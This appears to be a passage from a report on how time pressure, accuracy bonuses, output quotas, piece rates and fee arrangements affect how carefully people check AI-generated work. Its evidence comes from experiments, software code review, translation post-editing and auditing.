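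Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or inferior. In their first experiment, 159 people worked with and without timers in alternating five-minute blocks. When the AI's advice appeared together with the puzzle, overreliance rose from 51% without timers to 56% with them, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.13). The design was flawed, however, because people who had worked with a timer kept hurrying in later blocks without one.

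The second experiment avoided this by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with or without timers. Overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle was now significantly higher with timers (p = 0.008). Both groups received the same flat fee, apart from a $3 prize for the best performer in each, so the timers made people feel more rushed but hardly changed what a minute was worth to them. This is some of the better evidence that factors other than pay can make people rely more on AI.

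Swaroop and colleagues found that, under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice immediately relied on it more than people who had to give their own answer first. The people who saw it immediately were also faster, with no significant difference in accuracy, so their extra reliance was not obviously a mistake.

A strict time limit produced a different result in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). The study used short reasoning puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. People could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others. In the experiment on time, 485 people had either 30 seconds per puzzle or as long as they liked. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time under the limit and 74.6% without it. The limit did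 hurt accuracy on a puzzle that people had to solve without AI, which 32.6% got right under the limit, compared with 46.9% without it. Some of that loss comes from unfinished puzzles, which counted as wrong.

The two studies' results may differ because of how participants got the AI's advice. Swaroop and colleagues showed it on the screen, so accepting it saved time. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat, type a question and read the reply, all within the 30 seconds. A deadline should increase reliance on AI mainly where accepting its answer is the quickest option, as it is for an analyst who already has a finished AI draft.

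Both studies used puzzles that take about a minute. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to ordinary work in *Offloading Score*. They hired 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, and gave half of them one hour and the other half four hours. The score in the title estimates the share of the work that AI saved, using a language model's estimate of how many steps the work would have taken without AI. If a developer took 120 steps with AI and would have needed 200 without it, the score is 80/200, or 0.4.

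The average score was 0.45 with one hour and 0.31 with four (p = 0.018). Developers reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of their interactions with it when they had one hour and in 11.9% when they had four. They rejected it in 15.6% and 22.8%, respectively. Developers seem to have checked less when they had one hour, but Padmakumar and colleagues did not count the faults they missed.

Treating the result as evidence about deadlines is also somewhat circular, because the experiment was meant to validate the new score on the assumption that time pressure increases reliance. A more familiar measure, the share of AI-written code in the finished program, was also higher with less time (15.2% with one hour and 5.2% with four), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

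Padmakumar and colleagues also asked each developer ten questions about how the finished program worked. Developers who had offloaded more tended to know less, but the correlation was only −0.15. It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers excluded 11 developers who had relied on AI a good deal and still understood their programs well. Several of these 11 said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build. If heavy reliance reduces understanding in the other developers, a tight deadline also makes the next check harder, because someone has to relearn the program before changing it.

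### Paying for accuracy

If people skip checks because checking isn't worth the effort, paying them more for right answers should help. Experiments on this have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers paid participants for different things.

Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, people could accept the AI's label or choose one themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a 3-pence bonus if they had chosen the label themselves. The third group also earned 3 pence per correct answer, but their bonus for choosing the correct label themselves was 6 pence and applied only to photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

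Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to fact-check AI-written sentences. Some could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. The comparison covers 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They picked questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, and people could decline to answer. When money was at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. Shaw and Nave ran a similar test with their reasoning puzzles, paying 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. They also told the people they paid whether each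 answer was right.

| Experiment | What earned extra pay | Reliance on AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues, bonus on every photograph | Being right without accepting the AI's label | 50.5% → 13.0% | 64.3% → 63.2% |
| Holstein and colleagues, targeted bonus | The same, only where the AI was unsure | 50.5% → 19.9% | 64.3% → 65.3% |
| Jain and colleagues, no AI help | At least 80% right overall | – | 67.3% → 68.9% |
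| Jain and colleagues, with evidence found by AI | At least 80% right overall | Not measured directly | 73.3% → 72.4% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, AI on request | Right answers, with a penalty for wrong ones | 5.27 → 4.53 requests in 6 questions | 11% → 16% |
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles with faulty AI | Right answers, combined with feedback | Followed 80.0% → 57.7% of wrong advice | 30.7% → 45.5% |

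Neither change that Jain and colleagues found is statistically significant. The size of the reward does not explain the pattern, since their workers could earn an extra hour's pay, while Marcoccia and colleagues changed behaviour by offering dimes.

Whether a bonus improves accuracy depends largely on whether extra effort can find the fault. Jain and colleagues report that the bonus made their workers slower, so it probably made them try harder, but they did not give more right answers overall. Among workers without AI help, those offered the bonus did better on the sentences that the AI fact-checker had got wrong (67.1% correct, against 61.4% without the bonus), but this difference was only just significant (p = 0.049) and was one of many comparisons. When workers saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, the bonus did not stop them from following wrong verdicts. Making faults easier to find helped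 more. Workers who saw the search results and quotations that the AI had collected, without its verdict, were right 73.3% of the time with no bonus.

Effort helps much more directly on Shaw and Nave's puzzles, because people who distrust their first answer can often work out the right one. On a puzzle without AI, pay and feedback together raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. This fits the checking rule, in which a bigger stake matters only to the extent that effort can find the error.

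The 80% target may also have weakened the incentive in Jain and colleagues' experiment. A worker who expects to get two-thirds of the hard sentences right may think the bonus is out of reach, while one safely above 80% has nothing more to gain. Paying for each right answer avoids both problems.

People also have to know that the AI might be wrong. In the round of the film experiment shown in the table, which had 843 participants, those with money at stake were right 16% of the time if they could consult the AI and 27% of the time if they couldn't. Those with AI declined to answer only 8% of the questions, so they lost about 6 cents per question on average, which they could have avoided by declining every question.

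Saving effort doesn't easily explain this, since declining takes no effort. More likely, people believed the AI. In an earlier round with the same stakes, people with access to AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 but were right 17% of the time. Shaw and Nave found something similar without pay. Access to their chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

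A reward cannot correct such a belief unless people discover the errors. Shaw and Nave's participants learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right, which may account for much of the improvement. The experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of money. Even with both, participants followed wrong advice more than half the time.

Reminders about the stakes may also help. Marcoccia and colleagues first explained the payments once, at the start, and the stakes raised the share of questions that people with access to AI declined only from 1% to 2%. When a reminder appeared before every question, the share rose from 2% to 8%. But the researchers had also stopped asking for confidence ratings, so the reminders may not fully explain the larger rise. When the AI's advice appeared automatically and people could not avoid it, the stakes still raised the share of right answers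 from 7% to 14%.

Holstein and colleagues' experiment shows that people can fake independent work when a bonus rewards the appearance of it. With the bonus on every photograph, people often chose to identify the object themselves and then entered the AI's label. The rate was 45.4%, compared with 17.3% without a bonus and 31.8% with the targeted bonus. Some of the increase may not be copying, because people who identify more photographs themselves will agree with the AI more often. But several participants wrote that they entered the AI's label this way to collect the bonus.

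The targeted bonus looks better on accuracy, but it also slowed people down. They completed an average of 23.6 photographs with it, compared with 25.4 without a bonus and 26.9 with the bonus on every photograph. Multiplying by accuracy gives about 15.4 right and 8.2 wrong answers per person with the targeted bonus, and 16.3 right and 9.1 wrong without a bonus. The targeted bonus therefore removed about as many right answers as wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, as it would in the analyst's memo.

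Even the one-point gain in accuracy is doubtful. Holstein and colleagues report it as highly significant, with a t-statistic of 5.04, but they put its size at only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, the usual formula gives a t-statistic of about 0.5 for an effect that small, which is indistinguishable from chance. Their weighting method seems to count each participant many times. The same problem affects their most encouraging result, a rise in accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on photographs where people tend to do better than the AI. The fall in reliance is far too large for this problem to matter, so the bonuses clearly changed what people did, but it is uncertain whether they improved the answers.

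### From online tasks to professional work

The recruiters and developers were professionals, but most of the other participants were members of the public who did short online tasks for a few dollars. None of the participants risked losing a client or damaging their reputation. Professionals with more at stake should check more than these participants did, and their knowledge should help them find more faults.

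Other differences point the opposite way. Shaw and Nave's participants learned immediately whether they were right, while an analyst may wait months for a complaint or never hear of the error. An experiment also lasts about an hour, which leaves little time for trust to build over dozens of memos without errors. A countdown on a screen is a poor substitute for the time budgets that auditors and lawyers work under for weeks.

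Practice can change the results too. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, accuracy without AI help on the 280 difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. The evidence display that had helped before no longer made a significant difference. Showing workers everything the AI fact-checker produced, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers have to keep adapting AI assistance as people improve. An experiment with beginners may therefore not show well how an experienced analyst would use the same tool.

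Averages also hide large differences between people. Swaroop and colleagues could predict who would overrely on the AI in the second half of a session from how people behaved in the first half. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who seldom opened the chatbot did about as well whether its answers were right or wrong, while frequent users did much better when it was right and much worse when it was wrong. A firm's results will depend on which of these people it employs and what work it gives them.

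Holstein and colleagues expect the misalignment between effort and reward to be worst where there are many cases and judging them takes a lot of effort, as in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation. These fields often keep records of individual decisions, so an employer could pay for accuracy once outcomes are known. The researchers think this would be harder in jobs where salaries are fixed or outcomes take a long time to appear, and much consulting work has both problems.

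These experiments differ from current work most in their error rates. The AI recommendations were wrong or inferior 40% of the time in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's, and wrong nearly always in the film questions. Researchers need frequent faults to observe how people respond to them. If the AI were wrong 1% of the time, 72% of people who made 32 decisions, as the recruiters did, would never encounter a fault. The experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about people who work with unreliable AI, but very little about whether the analyst would notice one bad memo in a hundred.

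## Output targets and piece rates

People in an experiment mostly decide for themselves how hard to check. At work, an employer influences that decision by setting an output target or paying for each unit of output. AI gives employers a reason to ask for more output because it increases how much workers can produce in an hour.

Suppose an hour of the analyst's time now yields three times as much output, so it is worth $270 instead of $90. The 20-minute check of a memo then costs $90 instead of $30. Both thresholds triple, hers from 7.5% to 22.5% and the threshold for everyone from 0.75% to 2.25%.

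Some of the checks she drops as a result aren't worth doing. At an error rate of 1%, a check prevents $40 of damage on average, which justified $30 of her time but doesn't justify $90. But this assumes that the work she would do instead is worth $90. If she would use the 20 minutes to send out another memo unchecked, and 2% of drafts are faulty, that memo does $100 of damage on average. A manager who counts only the $90 the client pays for it overestimates the cost of the check.

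### How a quota uses up the time for checking

When AI makes a salaried analyst's time more valuable, she doesn't automatically feel the difference. If her output target stays the same, she has hours to spare and can use some of them to check the AI's work. If the target rises, she has less spare time, and checking can make the target harder to meet.

Suppose an employee has seven hours a day to produce memos with an AI assistant. Each memo takes her 10 minutes to prompt, format and send, plus 20 minutes if she checks it. She can deliver 14 memos a day and check them all. With a quota of 21, she has time to check about ten. A quota of 28 doubles her output but leaves time to check only seven memos, a quarter of the total. With a quota of 42, she has no time to check any.

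Her manager sees only the memos, so he may not realize that he is getting more of them in exchange for fewer checks. If she gets through a busy week by skipping checks and delivers 28 memos a day, he may conclude that 28 is a reasonable target for the next quarter, which makes a colleague who still checks everything look slow. Economists call raising targets in response to high output the ratchet effect.

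An October 2026 poll gives some idea of how often expectations rise after workers start using AI. Pollfish surveyed 1,068 full-time US workers in computer-based jobs for Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software. According to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026), 79% of them used AI at work. Among these users, 46% said they "were expected to handle more" after they started using it, and 5% reported a decrease. Asked what they did with the time they saved, 39% said they finished work earlier, 26% said they put it towards additional tasks and 15% said little changed.

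The poll cannot show that AI caused the higher expectations, because employers may have raised them for everyone. The results are also unweighted, so they may not represent all US office workers. Hubstaff's chief executive used the results to argue that most organizations fail to turn the time AI saves into capacity. The company has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells time-tracking software.

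In a US Census Bureau survey from March 2026, 15% of workers who had used AI in the previous week estimated that it saved them more than four hours. In Hubstaff's poll, 32% of those who reported savings put them at four hours or more in a typical week. Both figures may be right, because the questions differ and Hubstaff's figure leaves out users who saved no time. But the higher figure alone would exaggerate how much time employers could reclaim.

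Polls commissioned by vendors can show what workers say about their jobs, such as whether their managers want more output, but they are a poor way to measure checking. People may be reluctant to admit that they skip checks, and they cannot report the faults they missed. Even an accurate count of skipped checks would not show how many were worth making.

News reports of such surveys can also seem to contradict each other. *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'* (Hale, June 2026) reported that workers spend hours a week making sure AI does its job properly. *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* (Cawley, October 2026) reported that barely any workers verify what AI gives them. Both could be true of the same person. With a quota of 28 memos, the analyst spends 2 hours and 20 minutes a day checking and still sends out three-quarters of her memos unchecked.

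### Rewards for what an employer can count

Employers set targets for memos rather than for careful reading because they can count memos. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyzed the effects of incentives when an employer can measure only some parts of a job. One of their examples is a factory worker on a piece rate, which is pay per unit of output. If volume is easy to measure and quality isn't, the worker may raise volume at the expense of quality.

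In a simple version of their model, the analyst spends effort t₁ on producing memos and t₂ on checking them. The firm pays her a fixed wage w, plus a₁ for each unit of effort on output and a₂ for each unit of effort on checking, as far as it can measure them. Her effort costs her C, which depends only on the total. She chooses t₁ and t₂ to make this as large as possible:

w + a₁ × t₁ + a₂ × t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

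An extra minute of checking tires the worker as much as an extra minute of producing output, so she will do both only if the reward for output, a₁, equals the reward for checking, a₂. If the firm cannot measure checking, a₂ is zero, and any positive reward for output draws all her effort to output. If a₁ is also zero, she has no reason to prefer either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without extra pay, so she divides that work as the firm asks. A flat wage can therefore be the best contract even for someone who would respond strongly to a bonus. More generally, the harder checking is to measure, the weaker the reward for output should be.

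Real workers rarely go to that extreme, and the analyst still stands to lose $500 from a faulty memo. But a bonus for output adds to her cost of checking. Suppose the firm pays her $20 for each memo above her quota. She could send out two more memos in the 20 minutes a check takes, so the check costs her $70 instead of $30, and her threshold rises from 7.5% to 17.5%. The threshold for everyone stays at 0.75%, because the bonus only moves money from the firm to her. A rise in the value of her time would make some checks no longer worth their cost, but the checks she drops because of the bonus are all still worth making.

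In the model, the firm can restore checking either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing work. Removing the $20 bonus encourages checking as much as paying the worker $40 per check, and it works even if the firm can't see whether she checks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that firms should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A firm could pay one person by the memo and give another a fixed salary to check the memos. When AI drafts them, this split wastes little of the writer's knowledge, since the writer may know hardly more about the sources than the checker does.

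A separate checker helps only if the firm doesn't judge her by speed as well. In *The Verification Shift* (Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, 2026), the economists Matthias Fahn and Jie Gong warn that a reviewer rewarded mainly for speed "will tend to rubber-stamp output". They want firms to hold reviewers accountable for errors that surface later as rework, client complaints or audit failures. A reviewer would then lose more by missing a fault, but only if someone noticed it and traced it back to her.

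Fahn and Li make a related argument about everyone who uses AI. Polish used to be a rough sign of effort, but AI has made it easy to produce, so a firm that judges people by their documents can no longer tell who did the thinking. Checking takes time and nobody sees it, so people do too little of it. Fahn and Li propose promoting people for catching subtle errors.

Both essays argue from theory and offer little evidence. The proposed reward for each fault found would also have to rise as AI makes fewer errors, giving an employee who writes and checks her own memos more reason to plant a fault and find it. At an error rate of 5%, a reward of $250 per fault would be enough to make the analyst check. At 1%, it would take $3,250, although the check would still be worth making overall at its original cost of $30. Paying her $26 for each check would give her the same incentive at the 1% error rate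 without tempting her to plant faults, but the firm would need some way to know that she had really opened the sources.

The same reasoning applies to a doctor whose pay depends on how many patients she sees. If an AI drafts her replies to patients' messages, comparing a draft with the medical record takes time from the next appointment and earns her nothing. Her conscience and her licence give her reasons to check anyway, but a higher quota of appointments would make it harder to find time for each check.

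In academic research, output is counted in publications. *More Versus Better* (2026), a report by the AI task force of the journal *Organization Science*, concludes that language models and publish-or-perish incentives are together pushing the field towards more research rather than better research. The journal rejects most of the resulting low-quality submissions, so authors can write more papers without producing more good ones.

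### A software company that ordered a doubling

Software offers better data, because companies record who proposed each code change, who reviewed it and what happened next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineering productivity within a year, and chose merged changes per engineer per month as the measure.

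The company reached its target in the tenth month. The table compares the period before the announcement with the end of the study.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total number of changes (before = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing (before = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
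| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying the shares by the number of changes suggests that reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes in total than before. But the number of changes without a reviewer's comment roughly quadrupled, and the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. One would expect this pattern if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful review and a growing number of changes to review.

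A reviewer who approves a code change without comment may still have read it carefully and found nothing to add, especially if an AI tool had already pointed out the small problems. Company policy also caused part of the decline, because late in the study the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

He and colleagues had records of how long changes took to get through, but not of how long people spent reading them. After the announcement, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end of the process than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. They were also about as likely to get a human review as other changes, which suggests that the extra volume reduced checking of everyone's code, including code written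 without AI.

Careful review stayed slower than it was before the surge in volume. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a reviewer's comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The threshold for all changes recovered because more of them bypassed careful review.

The best evidence that this did little harm is that reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose less than changes overall. Developers filed 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many changes of all kinds. If human review had been stopping many serious faults and nothing had replaced it, reverts should have risen faster than that. The result counts against a sudden collapse in quality and is consistent with many of the lost reviews having been worth little.

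The revert rate is weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. A revert requires someone to notice a fault and undo the whole change, and security holes and code that is hard to maintain can go unnoticed for years. AI also makes repairs easier, so developers may now fix a faulty change where they would once have undone it. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than other work, to 2.6 times their earlier level. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed new faults or old ones that nobody had had time for.

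One test for faults counted how often developers followed up their own changes with a bug fix in the same part of the company's code. Within a week of an AI-labelled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a fix than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The test misses faults that a colleague fixed or that surfaced after two weeks.

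The study is better evidence about volume than about targets. Output rose by only about 10% when the target was announced, and most of the gain came as developers started using AI and gained experience with it. The study had no comparison company that used the same AI tools without a target. The typical change grew larger, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The target did direct attention to the number of merged changes, and a manager who followed only that number would not have noticed the decline in review.

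### Reviewers under pressure

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers whether they wanted to be more careful, which company records cannot show. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, they interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The table gives the share who had each experience at least half the time, and the shares who had it more or less often than before AI.

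| | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| Change went in without the review they wanted to give | 15% | 19% | 14% |

The last difference could easily be due to chance, so the clearest sign of trouble, at least by the reviewers' own account, is hurried review rather than missing review.

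The interviews suggest how targets contribute. One developer mentioned needing to merge three changes a week, which can count in performance reviews. Another complained that leaders assume AI can do a task in 40 minutes, while the time for code review is "not factored into anything". This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's case, in which the employer counts output and ignores the care that goes into it. But Newman and colleagues recruited most interviewees because they had heavy review loads, so these complaints may be stronger than average. The survey's response rate was 9%, and people annoyed about review may have been more likely to respond.

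In the same survey, 78% of those who answered the question thought that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse. AI tools can catch small faults and leave people more time to consider the design of a change, and 71% said that their reviews had shifted towards such questions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the complaints about shallow review, because a review can be better than it used to be and still fall short of what a larger and less familiar change needs. However, those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to it.

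Averages may also hide where checking declines most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Colleagues reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for changes that did was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, which suggests that it comes mostly from a few people who submit many changes. For contributors who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate was below 30%, down from about 50% for the same group in early 2024. The people with the highest output now get the least review, though they already got less than others before they had agents.

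### More code than finished software

Employers who reward coding activity also need to know how much of it ends up in a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, saved code changes rose by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and software releases by 30%.

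Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that still follows coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model gives an idea of how strong this limit is. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort in later stages, both starting at 1 and with equal weight. Finished output is then

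Y = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If the amount of code (X) rises to 2.8 and human effort in the later stages (H) stays at 1, finished output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code could not raise it by more than 26%. But if H also rises by 20%, output rises by 47%.

When changes queue for review, an author who spends an hour checking her own code loses little, because the code she would otherwise have written would mostly have waited in the queue. A reviewer's hour has become more valuable, because a thorough review of one change delays others. Moving checking from reviewers to authors therefore makes sense, and developers in Newman and colleagues' survey rated this among the most helpful measures. But a target for the number of changes rewards authors for producing more changes instead of checking their own code.

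The analyst's employer can make the same mistake. If her memos must wait for a senior colleague's signature, tripling the number of drafts may raise the value of her hour by only 30%. A check then costs $39, and the thresholds rise to about 9.8% and 1%. Valuing every draft equally would put them at 22.5% and 2.25%.

The difference between 180% and 30% can't be attributed to checking alone, because the later stages also include deciding what to build and when to release it. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads in four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not. Some of the extra code may have been of little use to anyone. A company can also remove the bottleneck by lowering its review standards, as the company that ordered a doubling did to some extent. This raises the number of finished changes without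 more human effort, and the benefit depends on how many faults get through.

### Piece rates for correcting machine translation

Translators faced this problem earlier than most professions. In post-editing, a machine translates a text and a translator corrects it, usually for a fee per word that is lower than the fee for translating from scratch. A translator on a piece rate has to fit her checking into the time that the fee pays for:

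time she can afford per word = fee per word ÷ hourly income she needs.

*How AI has de-skilled translation*, a Financial Times article on FT中文网, describes an extreme case. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, said that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. A translator who needs $30 an hour could spend ten minutes on each minute of video at the old rate, but only three at the new one, including the minute it takes to watch it once.

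Most cuts seem to be smaller. GTS Translation, a translation company, surveyed hundreds of translators in 2025. About half said they gave no discount for post-editing, because it can take as long as translating. Those who gave a discount usually took off 10–30%. Actual discounts could be larger, since translators may have been reluctant to tell a translation company they would accept lower rates.

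The effect of a rate cut on checking depends on how large the cut is relative to the work the machine saves. Suppose a 20% discount leaves the subtitler eight minutes to work on each minute of video. If the machine's draft saves her five minutes of typing, she has more time for checking than before, but at a rate of $1.50 she has much less.

Surveys mostly point to falling rates. *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) found lower rates and less work among freelance translators in Belgium and Switzerland. It also reports on the European Language Industry Survey, which in 2024 recorded an overall decline in both prices and activity among freelancers for the first time. Of the 654 freelancers from 42 countries in the 2025 edition, 57% said they earned enough from freelance work and 23% were considering leaving the profession. But in another European survey from 2024, about 70% of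 some 600 respondents said their rates had risen or stayed the same.

Surveys outside the European Union found similar results. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. More of them agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted towards post-editing, and 29.4% of the 197 who answered the question were thinking of leaving because of AI tools. In a survey by the UK's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI, 2026), people considering leaving most often cited too little work and low rates.

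The shortage of work complicates the effect of low rates on how carefully translators check. Extra checking takes time from other paid work when a translator's schedule is full. If her afternoon is empty, she gives up only free time, so she may check carefully even for a poor fee. On the other hand, she has less reason to fear losing a client who pays little. If she needs the money, she may also accept more jobs than she can do well when work does come in. These surveys covered pay and career plans but did not count errors in the finished translations, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

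The method of payment matters as well as the amount. An agency could pay by edit distance, which measures how much of the machine's text the translator changed. But a translator who compares a sentence with the original and rightly leaves it alone then earns nothing for the check, and she can earn more by rewriting sentences that were fine. Hourly pay avoids both problems, but the agency has to trust her account of the hours. Girletti and Lefer cite a focus group in which representatives of eight UK-based language companies considered hourly and edit-distance rates the least useful methods, although they recognized the drawbacks of per-word rates for freelancers. Per-word rates give an agency a predictable price, but the translator earns nothing extra when checking takes longer than expected.

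## Fees and time budgets in auditing and law

Auditors and lawyers take on much larger jobs than translators do and charge for them in several ways. The type of fee determines whether the client or the firm pays for an hour of checking.

### One audit under three fee arrangements

Suppose an accounting firm audits a small manufacturer. Staff time costs the firm $120 an hour, and the firm bills clients $200 an hour. The audit used to take 400 hours. With AI, the staff need 300 hours, 180 to prepare the work and 120 to check it properly, including everything the AI produced.

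If the firm bills by the hour, the client pays $60,000 and the firm makes $80 in profit on each hour of checking. A fixed fee does not depend on how long the audit takes. If that fee remains at $80,000, the price of the old 400 hours, the firm has plenty of money for checking, but each hour costs it $120 and brings in no extra revenue.

The client may also demand a lower fixed fee in advance because it expects AI to save time. Suppose it expects a 35% saving in hours and negotiates the fee down to $52,000. The partner in charge divides the fee by the billing rate and gives the staff 260 hours. Preparation takes 180 of them, which leaves 80 hours for checks that need 120.

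| | Hourly billing | Fixed fee | Fee cut in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee if staff do all the checking | $60,000 | $80,000 | $52,000 |
| Firm's profit if staff do all the checking | $24,000 | $44,000 | $16,000 |
| Firm's profit if staff skip 40 hours of it | $20,800 | $48,800 | $20,800 |
| Who pays for another hour of checking | The client | The firm | The firm, or staff in their own time |

Suppose an hour of checking costs the firm $120 and prevents an average of $300 in damage, of which the firm would bear $60. The check is worth doing overall. Under hourly billing, the firm gains $140 from it ($80 in profit and $60 in avoided losses). Under either fixed fee, the firm would spend $120 to save itself $60, so it does better by skipping the check.

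Hourly billing has the opposite fault. An hour of checking that prevents only $50 of damage isn't worth $120, but the firm still profits from it. The client's main protection is to question the bill. The incentive to check too much is weaker when the firm is fully booked, because it could bill the same hour to someone else.

The firm saves $120 by skipping an hour at either fee, and it could spend all 300 hours on the cheaper audit and still make a profit. A fee cut reduces checking mainly if the firm responds by budgeting fewer hours, or if the client becomes less worth keeping.

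### Why thin checking goes unnoticed

An audit is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after receiving it. An audit report looks much the same whether the staff spent 80 hours on checks or 120. The company's managers see some of the auditors' work, but the investors and lenders who rely on the report see almost none of it.

A firm's record is also a weak guide to how thoroughly it checks. Suppose 5% of companies have a serious error in their accounts. Full checking catches 80% of these errors, and checking that is 40 hours short catches 50%. An error then survives in 1% of audits with full checking and 2.5% of audits with reduced checking. If a fifth of the surviving errors become public, the thorough firm has a public failure in 0.2% of its audits and the less thorough firm in 0.5%. After 100 audits, the thorough firm has an 82% chance of a clean record,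 and the less thorough firm has a 61% chance.

Reputation and repeat business give firms a reason to check anyway, since a client that discovers poor work can leave and warn others. In this example, skipping 40 hours saves the firm $4,800 and raises the chance of a public failure by 0.3 percentage points. A firm that cared only about money would still do the checks if a failure cost it more than $1.6 million, which is 100 years of profit from this client at the reduced fee, or 36 years at the old fee.

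The threat of losing one client is therefore too weak to protect the checks, but the threat of losing many may be strong enough. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the scandal over its client Enron, so the loss can far exceed $1.6 million. Auditors also have professional pride and licences to protect.

The prospect of repeat business can also discourage checking. An auditor who wants to keep a client may agree to a fee too low for the work, or accept a weak explanation from the client's finance director.

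### KPMG asks for a cheaper audit

One of the world's largest auditors has used the prospect of AI savings to reduce the fee it pays for its own audit. In 2025, KPMG International, the UK-based organization that coordinates KPMG's national firms, told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on its savings from AI. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that KPMG threatened to find another auditor if the fee didn't fall significantly.

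Grant Thornton's fee for auditing KPMG fell from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025, a cut of 14%. KPMG would have paid in sterling, so the percentage may have been somewhat different in pounds. Besides citing AI, KPMG argued that its books were not especially complicated and that Grant Thornton knew them well enough after several years to work faster.

The case shows pressure on prices, but not that Grant Thornton checked less. At the $200 an hour in the example above, the $59,000 cut would pay for 295 hours of work. Grant Thornton may have saved those hours with AI, accepted a lower profit or reduced its checking, and the published fee is consistent with all three.

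Both firms declined to discuss the negotiations. Grant Thornton told the Financial Times that good audits rely heavily on human judgement and that its fees cover its people and their technology. KPMG International acknowledged that AI can make work more efficient but said developing and running it can add costs. Both points are reasonable, but a client cannot easily compare the savings with the new costs.

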